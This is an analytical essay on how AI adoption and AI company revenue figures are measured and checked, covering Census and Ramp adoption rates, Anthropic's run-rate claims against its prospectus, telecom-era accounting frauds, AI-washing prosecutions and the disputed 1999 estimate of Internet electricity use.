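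A hypothetical town has 99 shops with five workers each and one factory with 495 workers. Fifty of the factory workers use AI for an hour a week, and nobody else in town uses it. One percent of the town's firms use AI, 50 percent of its workers have an employer that uses AI, and 5 percent of its workers use it themselves. If everyone works a 40-hour week, they use AI for about 0.1 percent of all work hours. Someone could truthfully call any of these figures the town's adoption rate.

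### Why token counts can outrun useful work

Before a model reads a text, software splits it into tokens from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one becomes several. Developers typically charge for the tokens a model reads and writes. A token count measures how much text the models processed, both read and written.

More work usually takes more tokens, but token counts can also rise for other reasons. A model that reasons at length before it answers writes many tokens that the customer never reads. AI agents use even more, because they typically reread the record of the job at every step. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each one adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The agent reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 210,000. A less efficient agent that needs 40 such steps for the same job reads 820,000, nearly four times as many. Treating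 tokens as a measure of useful work is much the same mistake as mistaking UUNET's capacity for its traffic.

When prices fall, token use can also grow much faster than spending. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and expense software, can see what its customers pay AI developers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that these customers' spending on tokens grew 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic in October, while the average price of a token fell 21 percent in a month. If the figures cover roughly the same weeks, the number of tokens rose about 28 percent (1.013 ÷ 0.79, using the midpoint of the two spending growth rates). At that pace it would double about every 85 days, faster than UUNET's famous figure, while spending would take more than four years to double. One month is too short a period to extrapolate from, but a seller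 could quote the growth in tokens and a sceptic the growth in spending for the same customers.

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that token use by Ramp's customers is steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. This suggests that people still start and supervise most of the work, although some investors assume that agents working around the clock account for a growing share of tokens. The pattern is weaker evidence about customer-service agents, since they would also be busiest when the people asking them questions are at work.

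### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

The best source on how many American firms use AI is the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into six panels, according to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The Bureau surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm is surveyed every 12 weeks for a year. In late 2025, only about 20,000 of the 200,000 firms in a panel were answering, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve. The survey's estimate of AI use could be too high or too low if firms that answer use AI more or less than firms that don't.

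From September 2023, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes at first and about 10 percent did by late 2025. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could honestly have said no. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the figure rose to 17 percent.

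The change made the survey more useful but broke the series. A Census economist had opposed it for that reason, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. A government shutdown had also halted the survey from 1 October to 13 November, just before the switch. By the start of November 2026 the figure was 25.0 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's copy of the Census data. If the break is ignored, AI use appears to have risen almost sevenfold in three years (25.0 ÷ 3.7). But it rose about 2.7-fold under the old wording and 1.45-fold under the new one, a combined 3.9-fold rise. Most of the remaining difference comes from the change in the question's wording.

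Even the broader question may miss some use. The European Union's survey lists eight specific AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. Among European firms, use for any purpose is five times as common as use in production. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Bick and other economists applied this ratio to the 7 percent of American firms that used AI in production in early 2025, and predicted that 34 percent used it for some purpose. By October the same method predicted 45 percent, but only 17 percent of firms reported using AI when asked the Bureau's new question. The economists suspect that firms recognise more of their own AI use when they see a list of technologies. That is plausible, but it's also possible that the European ratio does not hold in the United States.

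The Bureau reworded the question again on 19 October 2026, after President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) documents that firms must now say whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets. More firms have since answered that they do not know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). The share answering yes hardly changed, from 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old name to 24.2 and then 25.0 percent.

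People have also used this survey to announce a decline too early. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data that seemed to show AI use at the largest companies slipping to about 12 percent. When Willison updated the chart a year later, the share of these companies using AI, as measured by the broader question, had risen from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October.

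### Asking workers and executives

The Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, measures AI use by individuals, which firms' answers don't show. The survey added questions about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in August 2024, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025, 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. About 35 percent had done so in the previous week, but only 12 percent had used it daily.

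Workers in the same survey also estimated how much time AI saves them. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put the saving at 1.6 percent of all work hours in early 2025 and 2.2 percent a year later. In a 40-hour week, 2.2 percent is about 52 minutes per worker, an average that includes people who never use AI. These estimates could be wrong, since METR's trial showed that people can think AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down.

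Figures for small groups in the survey need more caution. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that the share of work hours in which scientists used AI rose from 3.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7 percent two quarters later, then fell to 10.1 percent. A national survey reaches few scientists, so much of the jump could be chance, though their use may really have quadrupled in six months.

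Executives also report that AI use is wide but light. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. The executives reported that 69 percent of firms used AI, but that they themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

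### Counting payments

Payment records can measure AI adoption without relying on anyone's memory or the wording of a question. The Ramp AI Index counts a business as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product. In October 2026, 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers were adopters. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. The index also gives a company with a single subscription the same weight as one that spends millions.

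That matters because spending is extremely uneven. Kharazian reported that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the top 1 percent of firms spent a median of $10,200. Those top firms supplied 80 percent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic got from these businesses. If thousands of small firms bought their first subscription, the index would rise while AI companies' income hardly changed. Income could also fall sharply without moving the index if a few heavy users cut back but kept paying something.

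Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian wrote that 43.8 percent of "U.S. businesses" had paid Anthropic in August. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis wrote on its FRED Blog that "more than half of all businesses" had paid for AI in September. The Census Bureau's figure for AI use that month, paid or free, was about 24 percent. The bank named Ramp as its source and directed readers to notes on the index's coverage, disclosing more than the Commerce Department did on page 2 of its 1998 report. But an official website had again presented a figure for one company's customers as a figure for the whole country.

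### What the companies count themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic publish studies of how people use their chatbots, based on their own logs. Logs record what people typed, so they can show better than a survey which tasks people bring to a chatbot. But each company's logs cover only people who use its product, so logs alone cannot give an adoption rate. A study that counts conversations also gives more weight to heavy users. Bick and colleagues distinguish their survey measures from measures built on chat logs for similar conceptual reasons.

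Companies also decide what to count. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, said in an interview that searches on ChatGPT had reached about 20 percent of Google's. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the interview, OpenAI counts a search whenever a user's question triggers a web search. OpenAI could therefore raise the number by making ChatGPT look things up more often, even if people asked the same questions.

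The best-known adoption figure is ChatGPT's user count. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. In February, OpenAI reported over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. In December it gave a single figure of more than 100 million paying users. If that includes business users, the total grew about 70 percent. If it doesn't, the number of individual subscribers doubled.

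News reports can make such figures even less clear. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) does not say in its headline whether the count is weekly or monthly, and a monthly count would be higher. It also says Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says eight and a half. Facebook opened in 2004 and announced a billion monthly users in 2012, so eight and a half years is right. Comparing Facebook's monthly users with ChatGPT's weekly users understates ChatGPT's lead.

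Nobody outside OpenAI can recount its users or check how it handles people with several accounts. Comparing the count with obvious limits is an easy but weak check, because 1.2 billion is only about a seventh of the world's population. Hess (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, that internal company data showed the count approaching a billion. This is some reassurance, because OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion by the end of 2025 and apparently did not inflate the count to meet its own deadline.

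### Nine adoption rates for the same few months

In late 2025, defensible estimates of American AI adoption ranged from 12 to 78 percent. Most of the figures below come from Allen, who compared the Census and household surveys with a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The 32 percent figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, and the 45 percent figure from Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*. The table also includes the share of hours saved, from Bick, Blandin and Deming, for comparison.

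| Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Work hours saved by generative AI, as workers estimate them | Last quarter of 2025 |
| 12% | Workers who use generative AI daily | One week in November |
| 18% | Firms that use AI in any business function | Two weeks in December |
| 32% | The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | Two-week periods, November to January |
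| 35% | Workers who used generative AI at least once | One week in November |
| 41% | Workers who say they use generative AI for their job | No set period, asked in November |
| 45% | Ramp customers that paid for AI | November |
| 54% | Workers whose firm uses language models, according to executives | Asked in November |
| 78% | Workers whose firm uses any AI, according to executives | Asked in November |

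The workers' answers vary because the questions asked about different periods. Among the same people in the same month, 12 percent reported using AI daily, 35 percent reported using it in the past week, and 41 percent reported using it in general.

The rate of AI use rises from 18 to 32 percent when each firm is weighted by its number of employees, even though the firms' answers are the same. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most, and they provide 56 percent of American jobs while making up only 0.9 percent of firms. Ramp's rate is higher still, at 45 percent, in large part because it covers only businesses that chose Ramp.

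The gap between 32 and 78 percent is harder to explain, because both figures cover any kind of AI and both weight firms by employees. Weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78 percent, although Allen thought differences in units and samples were probably the main reason the surveys disagreed. Allen also suggested that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say their company uses AI. Someone would have to ask the same firms both sets of questions to find out how much each of these matters.

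### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the government and household figures best. The Census Bureau publishes its questions, methods and results, so Willison could redo Apollo's chart. Other researchers can repeat the household survey with a new sample, and some have run similar ones. Allen cites a separate national survey in which 33 percent of workers who used generative AI in December 2025 did so daily. The household survey implies a similar share, about 29 percent (12 ÷ 41). Ramp's results are public too, but only Ramp can recalculate them from the payments. User and token counts come only from the companies, and the public cannot check them.

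Independent sources give different figures for how many people and firms use AI, but they all show rapid growth. The Census Bureau's figure rose 45 percent in the year to November 2026, despite the odd new wording. The share of workers using generative AI at work rose 31 percent in the year to November 2025. Ramp's index rose 26 percent in the eleven months to October 2026, after a flat month in November 2025 that had led Kharazian to ask whether the bubble was popping. ChatGPT's reported weekly users rose by about a third between February and November 2026. The independent data make OpenAI's claim of rapid growth believable, but they cannot confirm its total.

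## AI revenue claims and what audited accounts show

Outsiders can't count OpenAI's users themselves, but they can check what an AI company earns once it sells shares to the public. It then has to publish accounts, and its managers can go to prison for faking them. Until then, it can choose which revenue figures to release and how to define them. Published accounts can also be false, as investors learned in the telecom boom.

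### How telecom companies inflated their sales

Carriers often sold each other the right to use part of a cable for 20 years or more. In a *capacity swap*, two carriers sold each other such rights at similar prices and at about the same time. Suppose each pays the other $100 million for 20 years' use. Neither has more money than before, but if each books its sale immediately and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, each reports $100 million of revenue and only $5 million of cost in the first year. Some swaps gave a carrier a route it needed, but investors who saw the revenue thought customers were filling the network.

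Qwest, a Denver carrier, booked many of these sales immediately. Global Crossing spread the revenue over the life of the contracts in its official accounts, but it also reported its own measure, "cash revenue", which counted the cash in full. Roy Olofson, a finance executive at Global Crossing, objected in a letter to the company's top lawyer in August 2001. The public learned of the letter only after the company went bankrupt in January 2002. Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, then investigated.

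In 2004 the SEC accused Qwest of fraudulently booking more than $3.8 billion of revenue, much of it from selling and swapping capacity. Qwest paid $250 million to settle, without admitting or denying the charge. The SEC's milder case against three Global Crossing executives concerned poor disclosure of capacity swaps.

Equipment makers raised their sales by lending customers the money to buy from them. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, a new carrier, which went bankrupt in April 2001. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could meet its revenue targets. Supplier lending is common and usually legal. The danger is that the supplier reports a sale even though it will be paid only if the borrower's business succeeds.

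WorldCom's fraud consisted mostly of understating its costs. The company paid other carriers to use their lines, partly under long leases it had signed because it expected rapid Internet growth. When growth fell short, these payments took up too much of its revenue, so managers recorded billions of dollars of them as investments instead of expenses for the year. A company that takes in $100 and spends $90 makes $10, but if it calls $30 of the spending an investment, it reports a profit of $40 for the year, less a little depreciation. WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found the entries in the spring of 2002 while checking capital spending. An investigation for the board later found about $958 million of improperly recorded revenue as well. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved WorldCom's 2001 accounts, so an audit did not protect investors from the fraud.

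### What "revenue" can mean

*Recognised revenue* is what accounting rules allow a company to book for a period. If a customer pays $1,200 in December for a year's service that starts that month, the company recognises $100 in December and the rest over the next eleven months. *Run-rate revenue* is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year, so the same customer adds $1,200 to the run rate straight away. A growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue over the past year. Its revenue over the coming year may be higher than the run rate, or lower if customers leave.

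Anthropic sells metered use of its models and subscriptions. It calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adding monthly subscription revenue times 12, according to a description leaked to Reuters Breakingviews in May and quoted by Willison (2026). Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the same formula when it disclosed a run rate of about $81 billion as of 31 October. Usage brought in 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If the run rate had the same split, it came from about $4.9 billion of usage charges over four weeks and $1.4 billion of monthly subscription revenue.

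A run rate that multiplies recent revenue by 13 also multiplies accidental spending. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. Willison (2026) noted that this would add $6 billion to a run rate. Under Anthropic's formula, it could add up to $6.5 billion, about 14 percent of the $47 billion the company claimed that month, even though the client would presumably set limits as soon as it saw the bill. The story is anonymous, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence about Anthropic's total.

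### Anthropic's claims and its accounts

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026 and amended several times before its shares began trading on 19 November, made it possible to check a year of run-rate claims. The company had announced run rates of about $9 billion for the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February, $30 billion on 6 April and $47 billion in May. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* pointed out at the time that the next figure, $65 billion at the end of July, came from an unnamed source. Ehsan calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September.

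The simplest check is to multiply each quarter's revenue by four. A second check adds up the revenue that the claims imply. Each run rate describes the four weeks before it, so on average it is about two weeks out of date. If revenue grew smoothly between the announced figures, and Anthropic reached $47 billion in the middle of May, the claims give the totals in the last column. (The calculation for late 2025 starts from a run rate of $4 billion in July 2025, which comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.)

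| Quarter | Reported revenue | Times four | Run-rate claims | Quarterly revenue the claims imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $8.2 billion | $9 billion (end of December) | about $2.0 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion (February), $30 billion (early April) | about $4.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion (May) | about $12.1 billion |
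| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion (end of July), $71 billion (end of September) | about $17.1 billion |

Anthropic's run-rate claims match its accounts to within about 5 percent. Revenue was growing so fast that it was much higher at the end of the first quarter than the quarter's average. This explains why the $30 billion figure is far above the $18.9 billion that first-quarter revenue annualises to. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic, so the comparison cannot rule out an error they share, but it does show that the company's books support the run rates it announced.

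The accounts also roughly support Anthropic's claim in February that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives recognised revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, or growth of 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold. The accounts cannot be used to check growth in the first of the three years because Anthropic had no commercial sales before 2023.

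Only some of the figures in Anthropic's prospectus are audited. US rules require audited accounts for full years, so the latest audited revenue figure is the $4.585 billion for 2025. The interim accounts for 2026 are unaudited, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The run rate is weaker evidence still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that it comes from internal data no outside party has verified, and that it is neither official revenue nor a forecast. The SEC does not vouch for any of these numbers, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

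Investors who lose money can sue a company over false figures in its prospectus, even if the figures are unaudited. That makes the quarterly figures better evidence than a number in a press release. The first audit of Anthropic's 2026 revenue should come with its annual report in 2027.

Anthropic had a lot to gain from reporting a high run rate. At the offering price, it was worth more than $1.4 trillion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, or about 17 times its run rate. If investors were paying a fixed multiple, which was only roughly true, each extra billion dollars of run rate would have added about $17 billion to the company's valuation. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion.

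### The critics, and the growth that did not last

Ed Zitron, a writer known for criticising the AI industry, was very sceptical of the $30 billion claim. In May, Willison replied to people who dismissed Anthropic's numbers because they came from Anthropic. He argued that the company had given them in fundraising announcements, so lying would be securities fraud, and that the prospectus would soon expose any lie. The fraud argument is weak, since the same laws did not prevent fraud at WorldCom. The prospectus argument is better, because a company that expects to publish its accounts within months has little to gain from a claim they will contradict. Anthropic's accounts did not contradict the claim.

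Some of the forecasts Anthropic gave investors in private turned out too low. It projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*, and the final figure was $11.555 billion. It also told investors to expect a run rate above $50 billion by the end of July, when the reported figure was $65 billion. Companies sometimes set forecasts low so that they can beat them, so this doesn't prove Anthropic was candid, but it is the opposite of what UUNET's executives did. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic showed prospective investors preliminary second-quarter revenue of "more than $11.5 billion", and warned that the figure might change, though it hardly did.

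When the October prospectus came out without third-quarter accounts, critics accused Anthropic of hiding a bad quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought 26 days was too short to prepare them and expected them in the next amendment, where they appeared a week later. The original prospectus also did little to hide third-quarter revenue, since it gave the figure indirectly, as 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, used this ratio to get about $16.9 billion. Bloomberg had reported $16.8 billion, and the amended filing gave $16.956 billion.

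Anthropic's growth rate was a worse guide than its revenue figures. Its run rate grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in the middle of May, doubling about every 57 days. At that pace, it would have reached about $370 billion by the end of October, but Anthropic reported $81 billion. By the following May it would have reached $4 trillion, more than a tenth of annual US GDP, so a simple bounding check could have shown that the pace would not last, though not when it would slow.

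Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, but only 47 percent from the second to the third, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If it had grown another 144 percent, third-quarter revenue would have been $28 billion instead of $17 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that this was also the first quarter in which Anthropic's revenue rose by fewer dollars than in the previous quarter.

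The slowdown has several possible causes. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. Without them growth would have been about 52 percent, so they explain only a little of the slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's models had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical use, and mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer. The run rate then rose 14 percent in October. At that pace it would double in a little over five months, compared with about 16 months at the August and September pace. Anthropic warned that growth would slow, possibly sharply.

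The spring figures would have misled a careful investor only if the investor extrapolated from them. The same was true of the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days in 1995 and 1996. Unlike telecom investors, Anthropic's investors got a new figure every few months, so they could see that the growth had changed.

### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which keep part of the price. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* uses the example of a customer who pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records *gross revenue*, the full $100, and lists the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI records *net revenue*, only the part it keeps, on certain sales of this kind. If the cloud company takes $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while OpenAI reports $80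 of revenue, so both have $80 left.

Under accounting rules, a company that controls a service before the customer gets it is the *principal* and reports gross revenue, while a company that only arranges the sale is an *agent* and reports net revenue. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which they are, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC. Both methods are legal, but a ranking that mixes them favours companies that report gross revenue.

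In April 2026, a leaked memo by OpenAI's revenue chief estimated that about $8 billion of Anthropic's $30 billion run rate, or 27 percent, came from counting revenue gross rather than net. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10 percent. Both sources may have wanted a particular answer, but their estimates can be checked against the prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If that half accounts for the whole difference, the lower estimate implies that the cloud companies keep about 12 to 20 percent of the price. OpenAI's estimate implies that they keep more than half, which would be a very bad deal for Anthropic. The cloud share of sales may have been larger in April, but it would have to have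 been far larger to make the $8 billion estimate plausible.

In August, Anthropic's reported run rate was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion. OpenAI's figure came from an internal message by its co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*. Taking 6 to 10 percent off Anthropic's figure leaves it roughly $19 to $21 billion ahead, so Anthropic was probably selling more by either method. However, nobody can compare OpenAI's claims with published accounts until it files its own public prospectus. The choice of method can also matter legally, since some AI laws apply only to developers above a certain revenue.

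Gross revenue may include payments from customers a company does not want to keep. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 to $2.3 billion. The accounts are right to include this money because the customers paid it, but calculating a run rate from it means assuming they will keep paying for a year.

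### When suppliers fund their customers

Amazon and Google sell computing to Anthropic and own large stakes in it. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, which all supply AI companies with chips or computing, agreed to put $26 billion into Anthropic's share offering, according to the Milwaukee Sun's summary of a CNBC report. OpenAI has similar arrangements. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed systems built on Nvidia's chips. A month later AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, also in stages as OpenAI bought AMD's chips.

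Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that then spends it on chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and owns shares in place of the cash. The shares are a good investment if the AI company does well, but if it fails, the chip maker has in effect given the chips away, much as Lucent did with Winstar. An investment is easier on the customer than a loan, since a struggling AI company doesn't have to repay it. But sales funded by the seller are poor evidence of demand, whether the seller invests the money or lends it.

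Ehsan points out that some of what Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, invest in Anthropic returns to them as cloud spending, and that it is hard to know how much of the demand would exist otherwise. Sales at Amazon's cloud business rose 39 percent to $46 billion in the third quarter, an increase of about $13 billion. Amazon does not disclose Anthropic's share. Anthropic's total operating expenses that quarter were $17.5 billion, so the Amazon computing it recorded as an expense cannot have exceeded that amount. The true figure must be far lower, because Anthropic also pays Google, other suppliers and its own staff. This limit is too loose to show whether Anthropic accounts for a small or large part of Amazon's growth.

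In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's running costs, including its cloud bills, were covered by customers rather than investors. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and at the end of June it held $131.7 billion, only about $9 billion less than the $141.1 billion it had raised. Winstar's customers never covered its running costs. Anthropic's may not continue to do so, since it has signed long-term computing commitments many times larger than its revenue and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

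Anthropic's revenue also depends on where its customers get their money. Some are start-ups that rely on venture capital. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If some of those customers were spending investors' money on products that lost money, a fall in share prices could reduce Anthropic's sales even though every sale was genuine. Its published figures do not show how much of its revenue is exposed to this risk.

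Suppliers can also record paper gains and losses on their stakes in the companies they fund, and these do not measure how much computing anyone bought. Amazon's second-quarter profit included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from the higher value of its stake in Anthropic. Alphabet later lost $8.7 billion in one quarter on its shareholdings.

### False claims about sales and about AI

An unusual definition and a lie can produce the same inflated number. A fair way to tell them apart is to check whether someone with the company's records and stated definition would get the same result. Anthropic's run rate passes this test, as far as its accounts can show, and so does its gross revenue. Some start-ups include signed contracts for services that have not begun in their figures. That is legal if they disclose it, though a buyer of their shares could easily miss the disclosure.

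Builder.ai seems to have overstated its sales to investors. The London start-up, which sold an AI-assisted service for building apps, raised more than $450 million from investors that included Microsoft. It collapsed in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. Bloomberg reported that the company had told investors to expect $220 million of sales for 2024 and that the real figure was about $55 million. No ordinary definition of revenue would explain that gap. Bloomberg also reported that Builder.ai and VerSe, an Indian company, had billed each other similar amounts for services that were often never delivered, which VerSe denied. If the report is right, the billing inflated revenue at both companies.

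A false story about Builder.ai then spread faster than the real scandal, which was about its sales figures. Social media posts claimed that the company's AI had been 700 Indian engineers pretending to be a chatbot. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, spoke to former employees and found that the company had built real AI tools and had also openly employed many human developers to write customers' apps.

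Albert Saniger, founder of the American shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app's AI could complete purchases on any shopping site without human help. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, and the SEC brought a civil case. The prosecutors alleged that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand. The trade publication *The Information* had reported in 2022, almost three years before the charges, that Nate relied heavily on human workers.

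The SEC had begun to bring such cases a year earlier. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. Delphia had falsely claimed that its predictive system used its clients' data. In June 2024 the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up, with taking at least $21 million from investors by lying about the company's customers, revenue and use of AI.

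Presto Automation is a less clear-cut case because its product existed and did use AI. It sold restaurants a system that took drive-through orders by voice. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-taking when most orders still required a person's help. Presto had also failed to disclose that the first version ran on another company's technology. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

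These cases are small compared with WorldCom, and several were settled without any admission of wrongdoing. They also tend to come to light late. Regulators acted on Nate after investors had put in their money, and a lender exposed Builder.ai's troubles by trying to recover its loan. An investor could have caught some of these problems sooner by getting statements directly from the bank, calling randomly chosen customers, and placing a few orders while someone watched how the company filled them.

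## Forecasts of demand for data centres and electricity

The telecom boom also produced a false figure about electricity. On 31 May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by its columnist Peter Huber and the energy consultant Mark Mills. They wrote that the Internet used about 8 percent of US electricity and all computers about 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of the country's power within a decade. They also repeated the claim that Web traffic was doubling every three months. The article appears in full in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), a collection of e-mails in which Lovins, an energy researcher, disputed its numbers.

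The figures came from a report Mills had written for the Greening Earth Society, where he was science adviser. The Western Fuels Association, a coal group, funded the society.

### Rebuilding the 8 percent figure

For each type of equipment, Mills had multiplied the number of devices by the power each one drew and the hours it ran. That December, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, repeated the calculation with better inputs in *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*.

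| Equipment | Mills (billion kWh a year) | Berkeley (billion kWh a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Large computers at major Internet companies | 72 | 5.5 |
| Smaller web servers | 52 | 2.1 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 |
| Making the equipment | 29 | 6.0 |
| Total | 295 | 36 |

For the largest item, Mills assumed 33,000 large computers, each drawing 250 kilowatts around the clock, half of it for cooling. The remaining 125 kilowatts was close to the 150 that the Berkeley laboratory's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew before cooling. A typical new IBM mainframe drew about 3 kilowatts. Koomey and colleagues quadrupled that to allow for attached equipment, added 50% for cooling, and got 19 kilowatts. For the number of web servers, Mills used a count of websites, although one server can host dozens.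 He also assumed that a PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, while the laboratory thought 200 was generous.

Some of the replacement figures were also guesses, such as five websites per server. The researchers had outside interests too, since the Environmental Protection Agency, which promoted energy-saving computers, supported the laboratory's work. But they gave a reason for each item, and a later study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little broadly agreed with them. If 295 billion kilowatt-hours was 8 percent of the country's electricity, 36 billion was about 1 percent.

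National statistics also counted against Mills. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) quotes the head of the government's Energy Information Administration (EIA), who told a House hearing that electricity sales had grown 2.6 percent a year from 1985 to 1995 and only 2.1 percent a year since. The Internet grew rapidly in the second period, so a large new use of power should have shown up in the sales figures, unless savings elsewhere offset it.

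The figure kept spreading anyway. In *Sorry, Wrong Number*, Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) found it or related figures in reports by five investment banks, including Salomon Smith Barney, Grubman's employer. Two publications attributed their versions to the EIA, whose head had told Congress that Mills was wrong. The forecast that computers would use half of all power also failed a simple check. If total electricity use grew as officially projected, all other uses would have had to fall by a third by 2010, while the number of households and industrial output rose.

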